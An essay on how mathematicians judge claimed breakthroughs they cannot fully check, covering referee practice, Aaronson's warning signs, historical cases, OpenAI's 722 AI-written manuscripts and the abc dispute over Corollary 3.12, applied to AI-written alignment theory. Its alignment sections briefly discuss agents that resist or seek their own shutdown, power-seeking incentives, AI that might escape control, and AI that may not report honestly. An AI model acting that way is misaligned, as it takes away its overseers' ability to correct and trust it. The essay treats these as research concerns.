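# How to judge a claimed breakthrough that experts cannot check: precedents from mathematics for AI-written alignment theory

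## What it takes for a proof to be accepted, and why AI-written theory raises the question

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, the theorem, from statements that mathematicians already accept. In principle, a sceptic can ask for any proof in enough detail that each step directly applies the axioms and the rules of logic. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, say this possibility gives mathematicians their rare ability to agree on whether an argument is valid. Their example is Edward Nelson's claim in 2011 that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic, contradict one another. The claim was far outside the mainstream, but it caused no lasting dispute because critics pointed out a subtle flaw and Nelson withdrew it.

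Authors almost never write a proof out that far. They write for colleagues, leave out what a colleague can supply, and rely on a few readers to decide whether the argument holds. This usually works, but it works badly when no reader can follow the argument, and AI systems that write long proofs in minutes are making that more common. Some AI safety researchers also hope that AI systems will write much of the theory people would use to judge whether later, more capable systems are safe.

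### From preprint to accepted theorem

An author usually begins by posting the paper on a preprint server, a public website that hosts papers before any journal has reviewed them, and presenting it in seminars. Seminar audiences mostly want the outline of the argument and its main technical steps, and few follow every detail. The author then submits the paper to a journal, and the editor sends it to a referee, a specialist who reads it in detail and reports on whether the proofs are correct.

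For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2023), the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and collected about a hundred technical referee reports. The most prestigious journals first ask senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether the result matters. They ask someone, often younger, to check the proofs only if that opinion is favourable. Usually just one referee checks the proofs, because the work takes so long. An average paper takes eight to ten hours, and in one case a referee spent six weeks doing nothing else. One editor thought that, for some papers, perhaps five people in the world could read through all the details.

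Referees seldom check a proof line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument, skim steps they could do themselves with known techniques, and spend their time on the steps they would not know how to do. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because he had worked on the problem himself and knew the difficulty had to be there. Referees also read known authors less suspiciously than unknown ones, though they become careful again when a known author moves into a new area. The American Mathematical Society asks only that the referee be "reasonably convinced" of a paper's accuracy. This way of reading suits human abilities. William Thurston observed in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* that people are usually poor at checking formal correctness but quite good at sensing where a proof may be weak.

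A single reader may not be able to check all of a very sophisticated proof. According to Granville (2023), in *Proof in the time of machines*, the community then accepts the proof if experts can appreciate the overall strategy and a specialist in each technique can verify the part that uses it. These readers rework the argument into their own terms because they want to use it in their own research.

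Publication only "adds a bit of certainty", as one editor told Greiffenhagen. Some journals refuse any paper that depends on a result no journal has yet accepted. But mathematicians typically find mistakes later, when they try to use a result or prove it another way, and the author is often the one who finds them. Mistakes in a paper that nobody uses can therefore go unnoticed indefinitely. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, allows for this delay by requiring publication, a further wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, adds a later stage, in which textbook writers restate the result in its natural generality and connect it to related results. He considers this stage the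 slowest and most valuable.

### Gaps, errors and counterexamples

A gap is a step that the author asserts without justifying. Every readable proof has some, since a proof without any would be too long to take in. But a step that looks routine to the author may be the one that fails. Referees rarely catch an outright mistake. Far more often they report that they cannot see how one line leads to the next, and they may not know whether the fault lies in the proof or in their own understanding.

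When a referee finds a gap in a proof, the author can usually fill it. While refereeing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Nick Katz frequently emailed him questions, which Wiles answered easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had earlier attended Wiles's lecture course on the proof without noticing the flaw. Wiles later repaired the argument with Richard Taylor's help. Other authors in his position have had to withdraw their papers.

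An error is a step that is false or does not follow. It invalidates the proof, but the theorem may still be true. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found a serious error in his own paper after a leading journal had sent him the page proofs, and he withdrew it; two years later someone else proved the same result. A counterexample is a case that meets all the conditions of the theorem but violates its conclusion, so it refutes the theorem itself. Klowden and Tao mention that AI systems sometimes assert that all odd numbers are prime. A reader can refute this with the number 9 without following any of the surrounding argument.

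A critic who can only point to a gap is in a much weaker position, because they cannot show that the theorem is false, and the author, who finds the step obvious, may see nothing to add. Greiffenhagen describes an editor who could get nobody to comment on a paper and learned at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but had not yet found a mistake. Most such stalemates stay private. Shinichi Mochizuki's claim to have proved the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers, is the conspicuous exception. Some people believe the claim, others disbelieve it, and many suspend judgement.

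Proof assistants, of which Lean is now the best known, are programs that get around the limits of human readers by checking every logical step of a proof. Someone must first rewrite the proof in a formal language, and the program then rejects any step that is not justified. The obstacle has been the work of rewriting. Klowden and Tao estimate that it takes five to ten times as long as writing the ordinary proof, although AI tools are shortening that.

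### Correct, checked and understood

A proof is correct if its steps follow logically. It counts as checked once competent readers, or a program, have gone through those steps. People understand it when they can explain why it works and adapt its ideas to other problems. The three properties usually occur together because an expert checks a proof largely by coming to understand it, and an argument that survives this is probably correct. But they are separate, and there is a historical example of each occurring without the others.

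Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, was published before anyone had checked all of it. *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018) quotes a review that acknowledges this and adds that most mathematicians assumed the proof was correct. A formal proof later confirmed the theorem. By contrast, Granville lists work by Vladimir Voevodsky and by Daniel Biss among the results that experts accepted for a while despite mistakes. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Independent checkers confirmed it, although Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he had yet to master much of the mathematics around it.

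Mathematicians have not yet agreed on how much the missing understanding matters. Tao would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification, and he suggests that authors who cannot give a clear expert-level talk on a result should not publish it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) holds that a formal certificate settles whether a statement is true, while the community's acceptance settles whether it is "yet mathematics". On either view, a machine can establish only correctness. That might be enough for a theorem about prime numbers, but engineers who use a theorem to judge whether a machine is safe have to know what the theorem means before they can apply it.

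AI-written proofs also weaken the shortcuts referees depend on. Human authors tend to leave traces of the places they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show a reader where to slow down. Tao warns that AI systems can remove these traces, so easy and difficult steps look alike. Klowden and Tao make a related point about what they call the "smell" of an argument. Mathematicians with poor intuition usually write proofs with visible faults, but an AI system can write one that looks flawless and still contains an elementary blunder. An author's track record is also a poor guide if the same system makes basic errors on one problem and outperforms experts on the next.

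AI systems can also produce proof attempts faster than experts can check them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) contrasts the minutes in which a system can generate a 20-page attempt with the days an expert may need to verify it. The attempts are often good enough to be worth checking. The second round of First Proof tested four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of the problems, expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one system, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. The online database of Erdős problems holds dozens of AI-generated submissions. Tao thinks many of them are likely to be correct, but no expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to do so.

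When experts do make the effort to check a proof, they usually reach a degree of confidence rather than a simple yes or no. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined the assessments of ten results that OpenAI had published and found no surviving confirmed substantive error in the principal ones. It allowed that gaps might remain, because human reviewers had not independently reconstructed every informal proof. The audit treats confidence as accumulating through formal checking, human reconstruction, reuse by others and public correction. These are much the same sources of confidence as before, with machine checking added.

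### Foundational alignment theory

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Much of the research is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure how it behaves and try a remedy. Foundational alignment theory, another part of the field, consists of definitions, models and theorems meant to specify what safety means for an advanced AI system and when such a system would be safe. It is largely about systems that do not exist yet, so theorists cannot run the decisive experiment and have to rely on argument, as mathematicians do.

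One aim of alignment theory is to define an agent that accepts correction, a property researchers call corrigibility. An agent that maximizes a fixed goal often has a reason to prevent its operators from switching it off, because it can't advance the goal while it is off. If the designers simply reward it for being off, it has a reason to get itself switched off. A satisfactory definition must rule out both incentives and still work when the agent builds or modifies other agents.

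Another product is a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine does. A machine may be unsure whether some huge number is prime, for example, even though arithmetic already determines the answer. The best-known theory, logical induction, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time, so that no efficiently computable strategy for betting at those probabilities could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

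The field also has theorems about goals in general. Alex Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most rearrangements of any given goal make it optimal for an agent to do things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as keeping its options open.

Referees and proof assistants can check whether the conclusion of each of these follows from its definitions. Judging whether the definitions describe the danger people had in mind is harder, and no proof assistant can do it. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers this judgement the main bottleneck. He thinks AI can help brainstorm formal versions of a worry but cannot yet replace the human who decides whether one of them captures it.

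### Leaving the theory to AI assistants

Few people work on such theory, and AI capabilities are improving quickly. Some people have therefore proposed that humans should stop trying to finish the theory themselves and concentrate on building AI systems that can safely continue it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a version of this proposal. He uses the alignment researcher Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" (for "minimum viable product") for AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of the best human experts.

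The argument is that building such an assistant is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. If people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build the assistant, and would then have fast expert help with the rest of the work. If they couldn't, the assistant might still make it possible. The plan requires AI to improve gradually enough that, for a time, systems can do expert-level research while people can still control them. Carlsmith expects such a period because he thinks an AI able to escape human control could probably also do this research, but he worries that the period may be short.

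*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* argues that a developer should defer to its AI once the AI's conclusions are better than those humans would otherwise reach. The developer might test this by withholding training data from after 2020 and checking whether the AI arrives at key discoveries made since then.

In both versions, someone must judge what the assistants deliver, and this is difficult. Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that experiments or formal methods can evaluate. Experiments give little help with foundational theory, and formal methods can check its theorems but not its choice of definitions. People have to judge the rest by reading the work and thinking about it, and alignment researchers already disagree about which human-written work in their field is any good. Someone reading a colleague's paper can at least assume that the colleague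 was trying to get it right, but may not be able to assume the same of an AI system. Whether anyone can evaluate such work well enough is disputed, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that serious errors could go undetected even if the AI systems never try to deceive.

In alignment theory, accepting a wrong proof (false acceptance) could lead a developer to release a dangerous system in the belief that a theorem covers it. Rejecting a correct proof (false rejection) would throw away usable theory when there may be little time to replace it. Mathematicians have made both mistakes and have found ways to make them less often. The question is what their experience shows about judging work that the judges cannot fully follow, and how much of it still applies when the author is an AI system and the theorem is about safety.

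## Deciding whether a claim deserves experts' time

A full check of a hard proof can take a specialist weeks, and most claims to have solved a famous problem are wrong. Mathematicians therefore have to decide whether to read a paper before they know whether it is right. In January 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, how a reader could decide this in ten minutes or less. People had been asking him about a preprint that claimed a fast algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. He declined to read it. Three commenters on his blog said the paper looked good, but it contained an error and the author withdrew it.

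### What a first look can tell

Readers usually notice the author's record first. A mathematician who has solved hard problems in an area is more likely than an unknown one to have solved another, and has more to lose by announcing a false proof. In 2012, Mochizuki's record was good enough that number theorists took his claimed proof of the abc conjecture seriously before they could follow it.

Specialists also ask whether the paper deals with the obstacle that stopped earlier attempts. Several approaches to a famous problem have usually failed, and people in the field know where each one broke down. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, claimed that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Experts had known for years which estimate was missing, and they could see that Zhang had proved a restricted version that was enough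 for his result. The *Annals of Mathematics* accepted his paper in about five weeks.

It also helps if a reader can state the main idea briefly and see why nobody had tried it before. Aaronson's example is the 2002 paper that gave the first fast, non-random method guaranteed to tell whether a number is prime. In his view, its new idea was to treat the question as a special case of a problem about polynomials, and the idea was new because researchers had only recently begun to work seriously on solving that problem without randomness. One of his commenters thought the same paper showed three of the ten warning signs, so competent readers can apply the same test and disagree.

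Smaller new results are another good sign. A method strong enough for a famous problem will usually also prove something easier, which specialists can check first. The opening sections of Grigori Perelman's first preprint on the Poincaré conjecture, from 2002, contained a theorem that removed a long-standing obstacle in Richard Hamilton's programme for attacking the problem. Experts could confirm that theorem fairly quickly, which gave them a reason to spend years on the rest.

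Aaronson's list uses only signs that a reader can find in the text. It leaves out the author's name because he sees a danger of elitism in relying on it. Some of the signs concern presentation: the paper is not written in TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics, or it spends pages on textbook material, dwells on practical and philosophical consequences, or begins with a firm claim and ends by saying that the method "seems to work". Another sign is that the author has misunderstood the question.

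The other signs concern the mathematics. The paper may build on no earlier work, go straight into technicalities without presenting a new idea, or contradict a proven impossibility result without mentioning it. Its approach may also seem to prove too much. For example, an argument that one kind of logic puzzle takes exponential time must be wrong if it applies equally well to a simpler kind that computers solve quickly.

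The last sign is that the techniques look too weak for the problem. Aaronson calls this sign the slipperiest, but often the decisive one. He imagines a friend who blindfolds you in Boston, drives around for twenty minutes and then claims that you are in Beijing. You may see Chinese signs, but you have reason to doubt him because the drive could not have taken you across an ocean.

*Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) discussed such lists as an initial screen after Vinay Deolalikar's failed proof that P ≠ NP and a dubious proof of the Collatz conjecture. Aaronson warns that a paper can fail some of his tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong. He takes comfort that in mathematics the truth comes out sooner or later, so people learn whether their heuristics worked, but this is too optimistic about the papers they reject. If nobody reads a correct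 proof, the people who rejected it may learn of their mistake only when somebody else proves the same theorem.

### Heegner, de Branges and Atiyah

This happened to Kurt Heegner, a German radio engineer and schoolteacher with no university post. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. Gauss had conjectured that exactly nine of the systems built from the square root of a negative number keep this property. By 1934 mathematicians had shown that there could be at most one more. In 1952 Heegner published a proof that there is no tenth, solving what number theorists call the class number one problem.

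Hardly anyone took notice of Heegner's paper, and those who looked at it believed it relied on results in Heinrich Weber's old algebra textbook that Weber had not fully proved. Specialists returned to Heegner's solution only after Alan Baker and Harold Stark published their own in 1966 and 1967. In 1969, four years after Heegner's death, Stark showed how to close the supposed gap.

Heegner's paper had one of the good signs, because its method also gave new results on a centuries-old question about which whole numbers can be the area of a right-angled triangle with fractional sides. But a reader had to know Weber's techniques to appreciate this, and Bryan Birch, who later developed Heegner's method, thought that by 1952 nobody knew them well enough. The neglect was a loss because the method was useful beyond the theorem. Number theorists now use "Heegner points", which grew out of the method,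 to study the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the Clay Institute's prize problems.

Louis de Branges had the opposite difficulty, because people knew he had announced results that turned out to be wrong, including a 1964 solution to a well-known problem about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. In 1984 he claimed to have proved the Bieberbach conjecture of 1916, which states that if a function of the form z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … never takes the same value twice inside the unit circle, then the size of each coefficient aₙ is at most n. Mathematicians had proved this only up to the sixth coefficient. De Branges's proof was part of a 385-page typescript, and few people wanted to read it.

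Two things rescued the claim. First, de Branges asked his Purdue colleague Walter Gautschi to test by computer an inequality that the proof needed. It held in the cases Gautschi tried. Gautschi then telephoned Richard Askey, an expert on such inequalities, who recognized it as one that he and George Gasper had already proved. Second, de Branges spent part of 1984 in Leningrad, where a seminar went through the argument with him. Its members included Isaak Milin, whose stronger conjecture de Branges had actually proved. They confirmed the proof and helped simplify it, and the published version runs to 16 pages.

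The sceptics had some reason for doubt. De Branges later claimed several times to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and specialists did not accept those proofs. A record like his is a good reason to give a paper lower priority, but it can't show that a particular proof is wrong.

In September 2018, Michael Atiyah, an 89-year-old winner of the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, told an audience in Heidelberg that he had a simple proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Newspapers around the world reported it. His five-page paper relied on what he called the Todd function, which came from his attempt to derive a constant of physics, and used almost nothing specific to the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis. Specialists soon concluded that it was not a proof. The techniques were plainly too weak by Aaronson's tests. Atiyah's recent record was also a warning, since experts had not accepted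 two other proofs he had announced in 2016 and 2017.

Atiyah's reputation brought his paper publicity but did not get the proof accepted, and the paper's five pages took little time to read. Experts wrongly dismissed Heegner's proof, which delayed its acceptance by fifteen years. A filter has to balance the risk of reviewing wrong claims against the risk of dismissing correct ones, and a rough calculation shows how.

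### What filtering saves and loses

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose experts receive 1,000 claims, of which ten (1%) are right. A ten-minute first look at each paper passes 90% of the right claims and 5% of the wrong ones. That leaves nine right claims and about 49 wrong ones, so about 15% of the remaining claims are right. If a full check takes 200 expert hours, or five weeks of full-time work, checking the remaining claims takes about 11,700 hours, plus fewer than 170 for the first look. Fully checking all 1,000 would take 200,000 hours.

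The filter that saves experts this time also rejects one in ten correct proofs, and the experts do not know which ones. Most of the claims that pass are still wrong, so passing the filter is a reason to read a paper but not to believe it.

Now suppose that wrong claims become more polished and 20% of them pass instead of 5%. About 207 claims remain, of which only 4% are right, and reading them takes 41,400 hours. The experts find the same nine proofs but spend 4,600 hours on each proof found, instead of 1,300. They could tighten the filter to save time, but they would probably reject more proofs like Heegner's.

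### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI can change every number in that calculation. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results came from a fixed procedure averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the famous claims, including a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, wrote that this result would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal.

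Even a first look at the papers was a burden. At ten minutes each, one reader would need about 120 hours to get through 722 manuscripts. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Peter Woit, a critic of the release, complained in *Slopocalypse* that after scrolling through long lists of papers he had seen only a fraction of them. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objected to the whole exercise, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", as The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports.

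Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two took from it. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), drawing on Scientific American, credits experts. Because one error can invalidate several related papers, someone with limited time should start with the manuscript that the others depend on.

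Specialists have since said very different things about individual papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that other researchers found nonsensical explanations and previously proved results. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and thought only seven were relevant.

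A much more favourable report came from operator algebras, the study of infinite-dimensional analogues of matrices. The field's most famous open problem asked whether certain algebras built from free groups, the free group factors, are all the same, and OpenAI's model produced a proof that they are. Three days after the release, Yasuyuki Kawahigashi (河東泰之) described a conversation with an unnamed specialist on his news page, *河東セミナーニュース (2026年)*. The specialist said that the paper was correct, that a shorter and clearer version was on the way, and that the idea would solve related problems too. The specialist also thought the field had been looking in the wrong direction for thirty years. Mathematicians hope to find an idea that an expert can restate and that leads to new results, and this report describes one, though it is a second-hand account of one person's opinion.

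Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His view would change the illustrative calculation considerably. If 70% of the 1,000 claims were right, the original filter would pass 645, of which almost 98% would be right, and reading them would take 129,000 hours. The filter would also reject 70 correct proofs. When most claims are right, screening for plausibility achieves little, and experts do better to choose the most important results, as Buzzard began to do.

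That would be a poor policy for AI-written proofs in general. OpenAI used a strong model and published only the results it judged significant. A proof an amateur gets from a chatbot may come from a population in which 1% are right, yet it can look like one of OpenAI's.

### Signals that AI weakens

Four months before the release, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) warned of this difficulty. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. The first threat it lists is that automated techniques can produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs, which puts increasing pressure on the review system.

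Presentation has lost most of its value as evidence of whether a claim deserves experts' time. An AI system can write a false proof that is perfectly typeset, has no textbook padding and doesn't weaken its claims towards the end. Bad writing is also weaker evidence against a proof than it used to be. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that OpenAI's 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, was technically correct, but one of them said that it "is not written for humans".

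An AI author also has no reputation to lose. The same model wrote the free group factor paper and the three papers that OpenAI withdrew, so knowing the author does little to help tell them apart. OpenAI has a reputation, but it described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some might contain errors, so it risked little of that reputation on any single one.

A person who vouches for a paper can restore some of this signal. The Leiden Declaration makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of what they publish, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that no machine check replaces this responsibility. In late October, OpenAI tried another arrangement for a claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI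 withheld the 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them, and the committee wanted to be convinced of the proof before releasing it. If the five vouch for the proof, others will have a reason to read it, but they cannot test it until it is released.

Aaronson's distrust of papers without a new idea also needs revising. He reasoned that if standard manipulations could solve a famous problem, someone would almost certainly have solved it already. That is a reasonable assumption about human researchers, who run out of time and patience. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes an earlier OpenAI result whose key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, and attributes it to superhuman patience rather than a profound leap. An unremarkable method is therefore weaker evidence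 against a proof when a machine did the searching.

A Lean proof is a useful new signal because a reader can see whether one exists before reading the paper. About 42% of the main results in the October release had one, and Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced those first. But the Leiden Declaration extends its warning to formalizations, since the statement in the code may not match the one in the paper. Asking another AI system for an opinion is even quicker. When Information Age asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". Such verdicts are of little use as a filter unless someone measures how often they are right.

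Signals that depend on the mathematics itself lose the least reliability when an AI system writes the paper. A conflict with a proven impossibility result is as damaging as before, and so is an argument that proves too much. It still matters whether the author has dealt with the known obstacle, but the introduction is no longer good evidence of this, because an AI system can convincingly describe a solution that the proof doesn't contain. A specialist has to find where the obstacle should arise in the proof and check how the proof handles it.

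## Finding the step a proof depends on: the abc conjecture and Corollary 3.12

Specialists who searched Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture for the step it depends on kept reaching the same inequality, Corollary 3.12 in the third of his four papers. In 2018, the number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that this inequality does not follow from what comes before it. Mochizuki replied that they had refuted a different theory. The two sides disagree about whether several identical copies of a mathematical object can be treated as one object, and a reader needs only an outline of the theory to see why this matters.

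### What the conjecture says

Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed the abc conjecture in 1985. It concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common prime factor and satisfy a + b = c. The radical of such a triple, written rad(abc), is the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (Aberdein, 2022) gives two small examples. In 15 + 28 = 43, the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 43, so the radical is 9,030, which is far more than 43. In 1 + 63 = 64, the primes are 2, 3 and 7, so the radical is 42, which is less than 64.

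Triples in which c exceeds the radical are rare, because the three numbers have to contain high powers of small primes. But there are infinitely many of them, including 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81, 1 + 728 = 729 and so on through the powers of 9. The conjecture therefore sets the bar slightly higher. It states that for every number ε above 0, only finitely many triples satisfy

c > rad(abc)^(1+ε).

Mathematicians compare triples by their quality, which is log c divided by log rad(abc). This is the power to which one must raise the radical to get c. The triple 1 + 63 = 64 has a quality of about 1.11. Éric Reyssat found a much more extreme one:

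2 + 3¹⁰ · 109 = 23⁵, or 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343.

Its radical is 2 · 3 · 23 · 109 = 15,042 and its quality is about 1.63. If the conjecture is true, then for any fixed number above 1, such as 1.1 or 1.01, only finitely many triples have a higher quality.

A proof of the abc conjecture would matter because many questions in number theory depend on how addition interacts with multiplication, and the conjecture limits this interaction in general. Fermat's Last Theorem shows how strong the limit is. Suppose that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where x, y and z have no common factor and n is at least 4. The radical of this triple is at most xyz, which is less than z³. So zⁿ is larger than the radical to the power 4/3, which means the triple's quality is above 4/3. The abc conjecture allows only finitely many such triples across all exponents n. This short argument leaves a finite number of possible exceptions,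 which Wiles's proof rules out. Scholze and Stix add that abc is a special case of a wider inequality conjectured by Paul Vojta, and that Mochizuki's method would prove a strong version of that inequality for curves.

### From three numbers to a curve

Mochizuki posted his four papers, about 500 pages in all, in August 2012. They set out what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, and rely on an even larger body of his earlier work. The theory works with elliptic curves, curves given by a certain kind of cubic equation.

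Number theorists usually turn a triple into the elliptic curve y² = x(x − a)(x + b). The right-hand side is zero at x = 0, x = a and x = −b. If we work with remainders on division by a prime that divides a, b or c, two of these values coincide and the curve degenerates. Such primes are called the bad primes of the curve, and they are essentially the primes in the radical.

At each bad prime, a number q called the Tate parameter measures how severely the curve degenerates. Except at the prime 2, which needs separate treatment, q contains the bad prime twice as many times as the product abc does. For Reyssat's triple, q contains twenty factors of 3 at the prime 3, ten of 23 at 23 and two of 109 at 109, while the radical contains each of these primes once.

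Let Q be the sum of the logarithms of all these factors. Let D be the corresponding sum with each bad prime counted once, plus a term for the number system in which the curve's coefficients lie. The aim is to show that Q/6 is hardly larger than D. Up to a small error, Q/6 is the curve's height, which measures the size of the numbers needed to describe the curve. When a and b are similar in size, the height is close to log c, so the bound on Q gives the abc inequality. Mochizuki reduces the remaining triples, including lopsided ones like Reyssat's, to well-behaved curves over larger number systems. Scholze and Stix describe this reduction without objecting to it.

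### Two copies that share only multiplication

IUT is meant to supply the bound on Q. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) explains the central idea with a simplified picture that uses the ordinary integers. Raising integers to the N-th power, where N is a whole number of at least 2, preserves multiplication, because (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition. For example, 1 + 2 = 3, but 1² + 2² is 5, not 3².

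Suppose we take two copies of the integers, left and right, and glue each nonzero number x on the right to xᴺ on the left. With N = 2, the right-hand 3 is glued to the left-hand 9. The product of two numbers on the right is then glued to the product of their partners on the left, but the same isn't true of sums.

The size of a glued number also depends on which copy we measure it in. If its logarithm is h in the right copy, it is N·h in the left. Suppose a procedure could start from the shared multiplicative material and recover enough of the addition in both copies to compare these sizes with an error of at most E. It would show that N·h and h differ by at most E, so a bound on the error would also bound the number's size, with h at most E/(N − 1).

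This cannot work for the ordinary integers, because they can be arbitrarily large, and Mochizuki says the task looks hopeless for them. He mentions two settings where something similar works. One is arithmetic with remainders modulo a prime p, where raising to the p-th power respects addition. The other is an argument by Gerd Faltings that, under an extra assumption, the height of an elliptic curve stays the same under certain maps between curves. IUT has to use the special structure of elliptic curves to make the comparison possible, and the error may grow with D.

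The full theory replaces each copy of the integers with a Hodge theatre, a package containing the curve and the number systems around it, and replaces the N-th power with a more elaborate rule. Mochizuki chooses a prime ℓ at least as large as the square root of the curve's height, and takes r to be a 2ℓ-th root of the Tate parameter q. In the left theatre he forms the powers r, r⁴, r⁹ and so on, with exponents j² for j from 1 to (ℓ − 1)/2. The exponents are squares because these powers are values of the theta function, a classical series with square exponents. A gluing called the Θ-link (theta-link) attaches these powers to the single number r in the right theatre.

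The Θ-link also preserves the symmetry groups of the number systems, considered as abstract groups. Mochizuki therefore uses anabelian geometry, the study of when one can reconstruct a curve or a number system from its symmetries. He had proved powerful theorems in this field before the IUT papers. He hopes to use the groups shared by both theatres to describe the left-hand powers of r in terms of the right-hand theatre. The description is ambiguous in three controlled ways, so it gives a region of possibilities instead of a single object. Mochizuki claims to construct this region in Theorem 3.11 of the third paper.

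Corollary 3.12 compares the region's size with that of r, measured in the right-hand theatre. It asserts that r is no larger than the region allows. A small case shows how this would bound Q, although ℓ would be much larger in practice. If ℓ = 11, then j runs from 1 to 5 and the exponents are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, with an average of 11. In the approximate form that Scholze and Stix give, the inequality is then

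−Q/22 ≤ 3D − 11 · Q/22.

The left side is the size of r. It is negative because a number divisible by a high power of a prime counts as small at that prime. On the right, 3D allows for the blur, and the factor 11 is the average of the squares. Rearranging gives Q/6 ≤ 1.1 · D. As ℓ grows, the factor 1.1 falls towards 1, and the other errors become small compared with the height. The resulting bound is as strong as the abc conjecture requires.

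### How critics narrowed the search

Few people had read all of IUT closely, but a reader could start from the conclusion and work backwards. The fourth paper derives the abc conjecture from Corollary 3.12 by calculations that other number theorists can follow. Aberdein describes the several hundred pages before the corollary as mostly introducing new concepts, along with theorems whose brief proofs appeal to the definitions. Corollary 3.12 connects those pages to familiar mathematics, so if they can be used to bound a number, that has to become apparent in the corollary.

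Dupuy and Hilado (2020), in *Probabilistic Szpiro, Baby Szpiro, and Explicit Szpiro from Mochizuki's Corollary 3.12*, assumed the corollary and a statement about how the curve behaves over the real and complex numbers. From these they derived explicit versions of Szpiro's inequality, which bounds a quantity closely related to Q by one in which each bad prime counts about once. Their results are weaker than Mochizuki's, with an exponent near 24 where he aims at 6, and one of their constants is 84,372,107,405. But their proofs are easier to follow, and readers can check them without deciding whether the corollary is true. Corollary 3.12 is therefore a decisive step, because a substantial bound follows from it by methods that other mathematicians understand.

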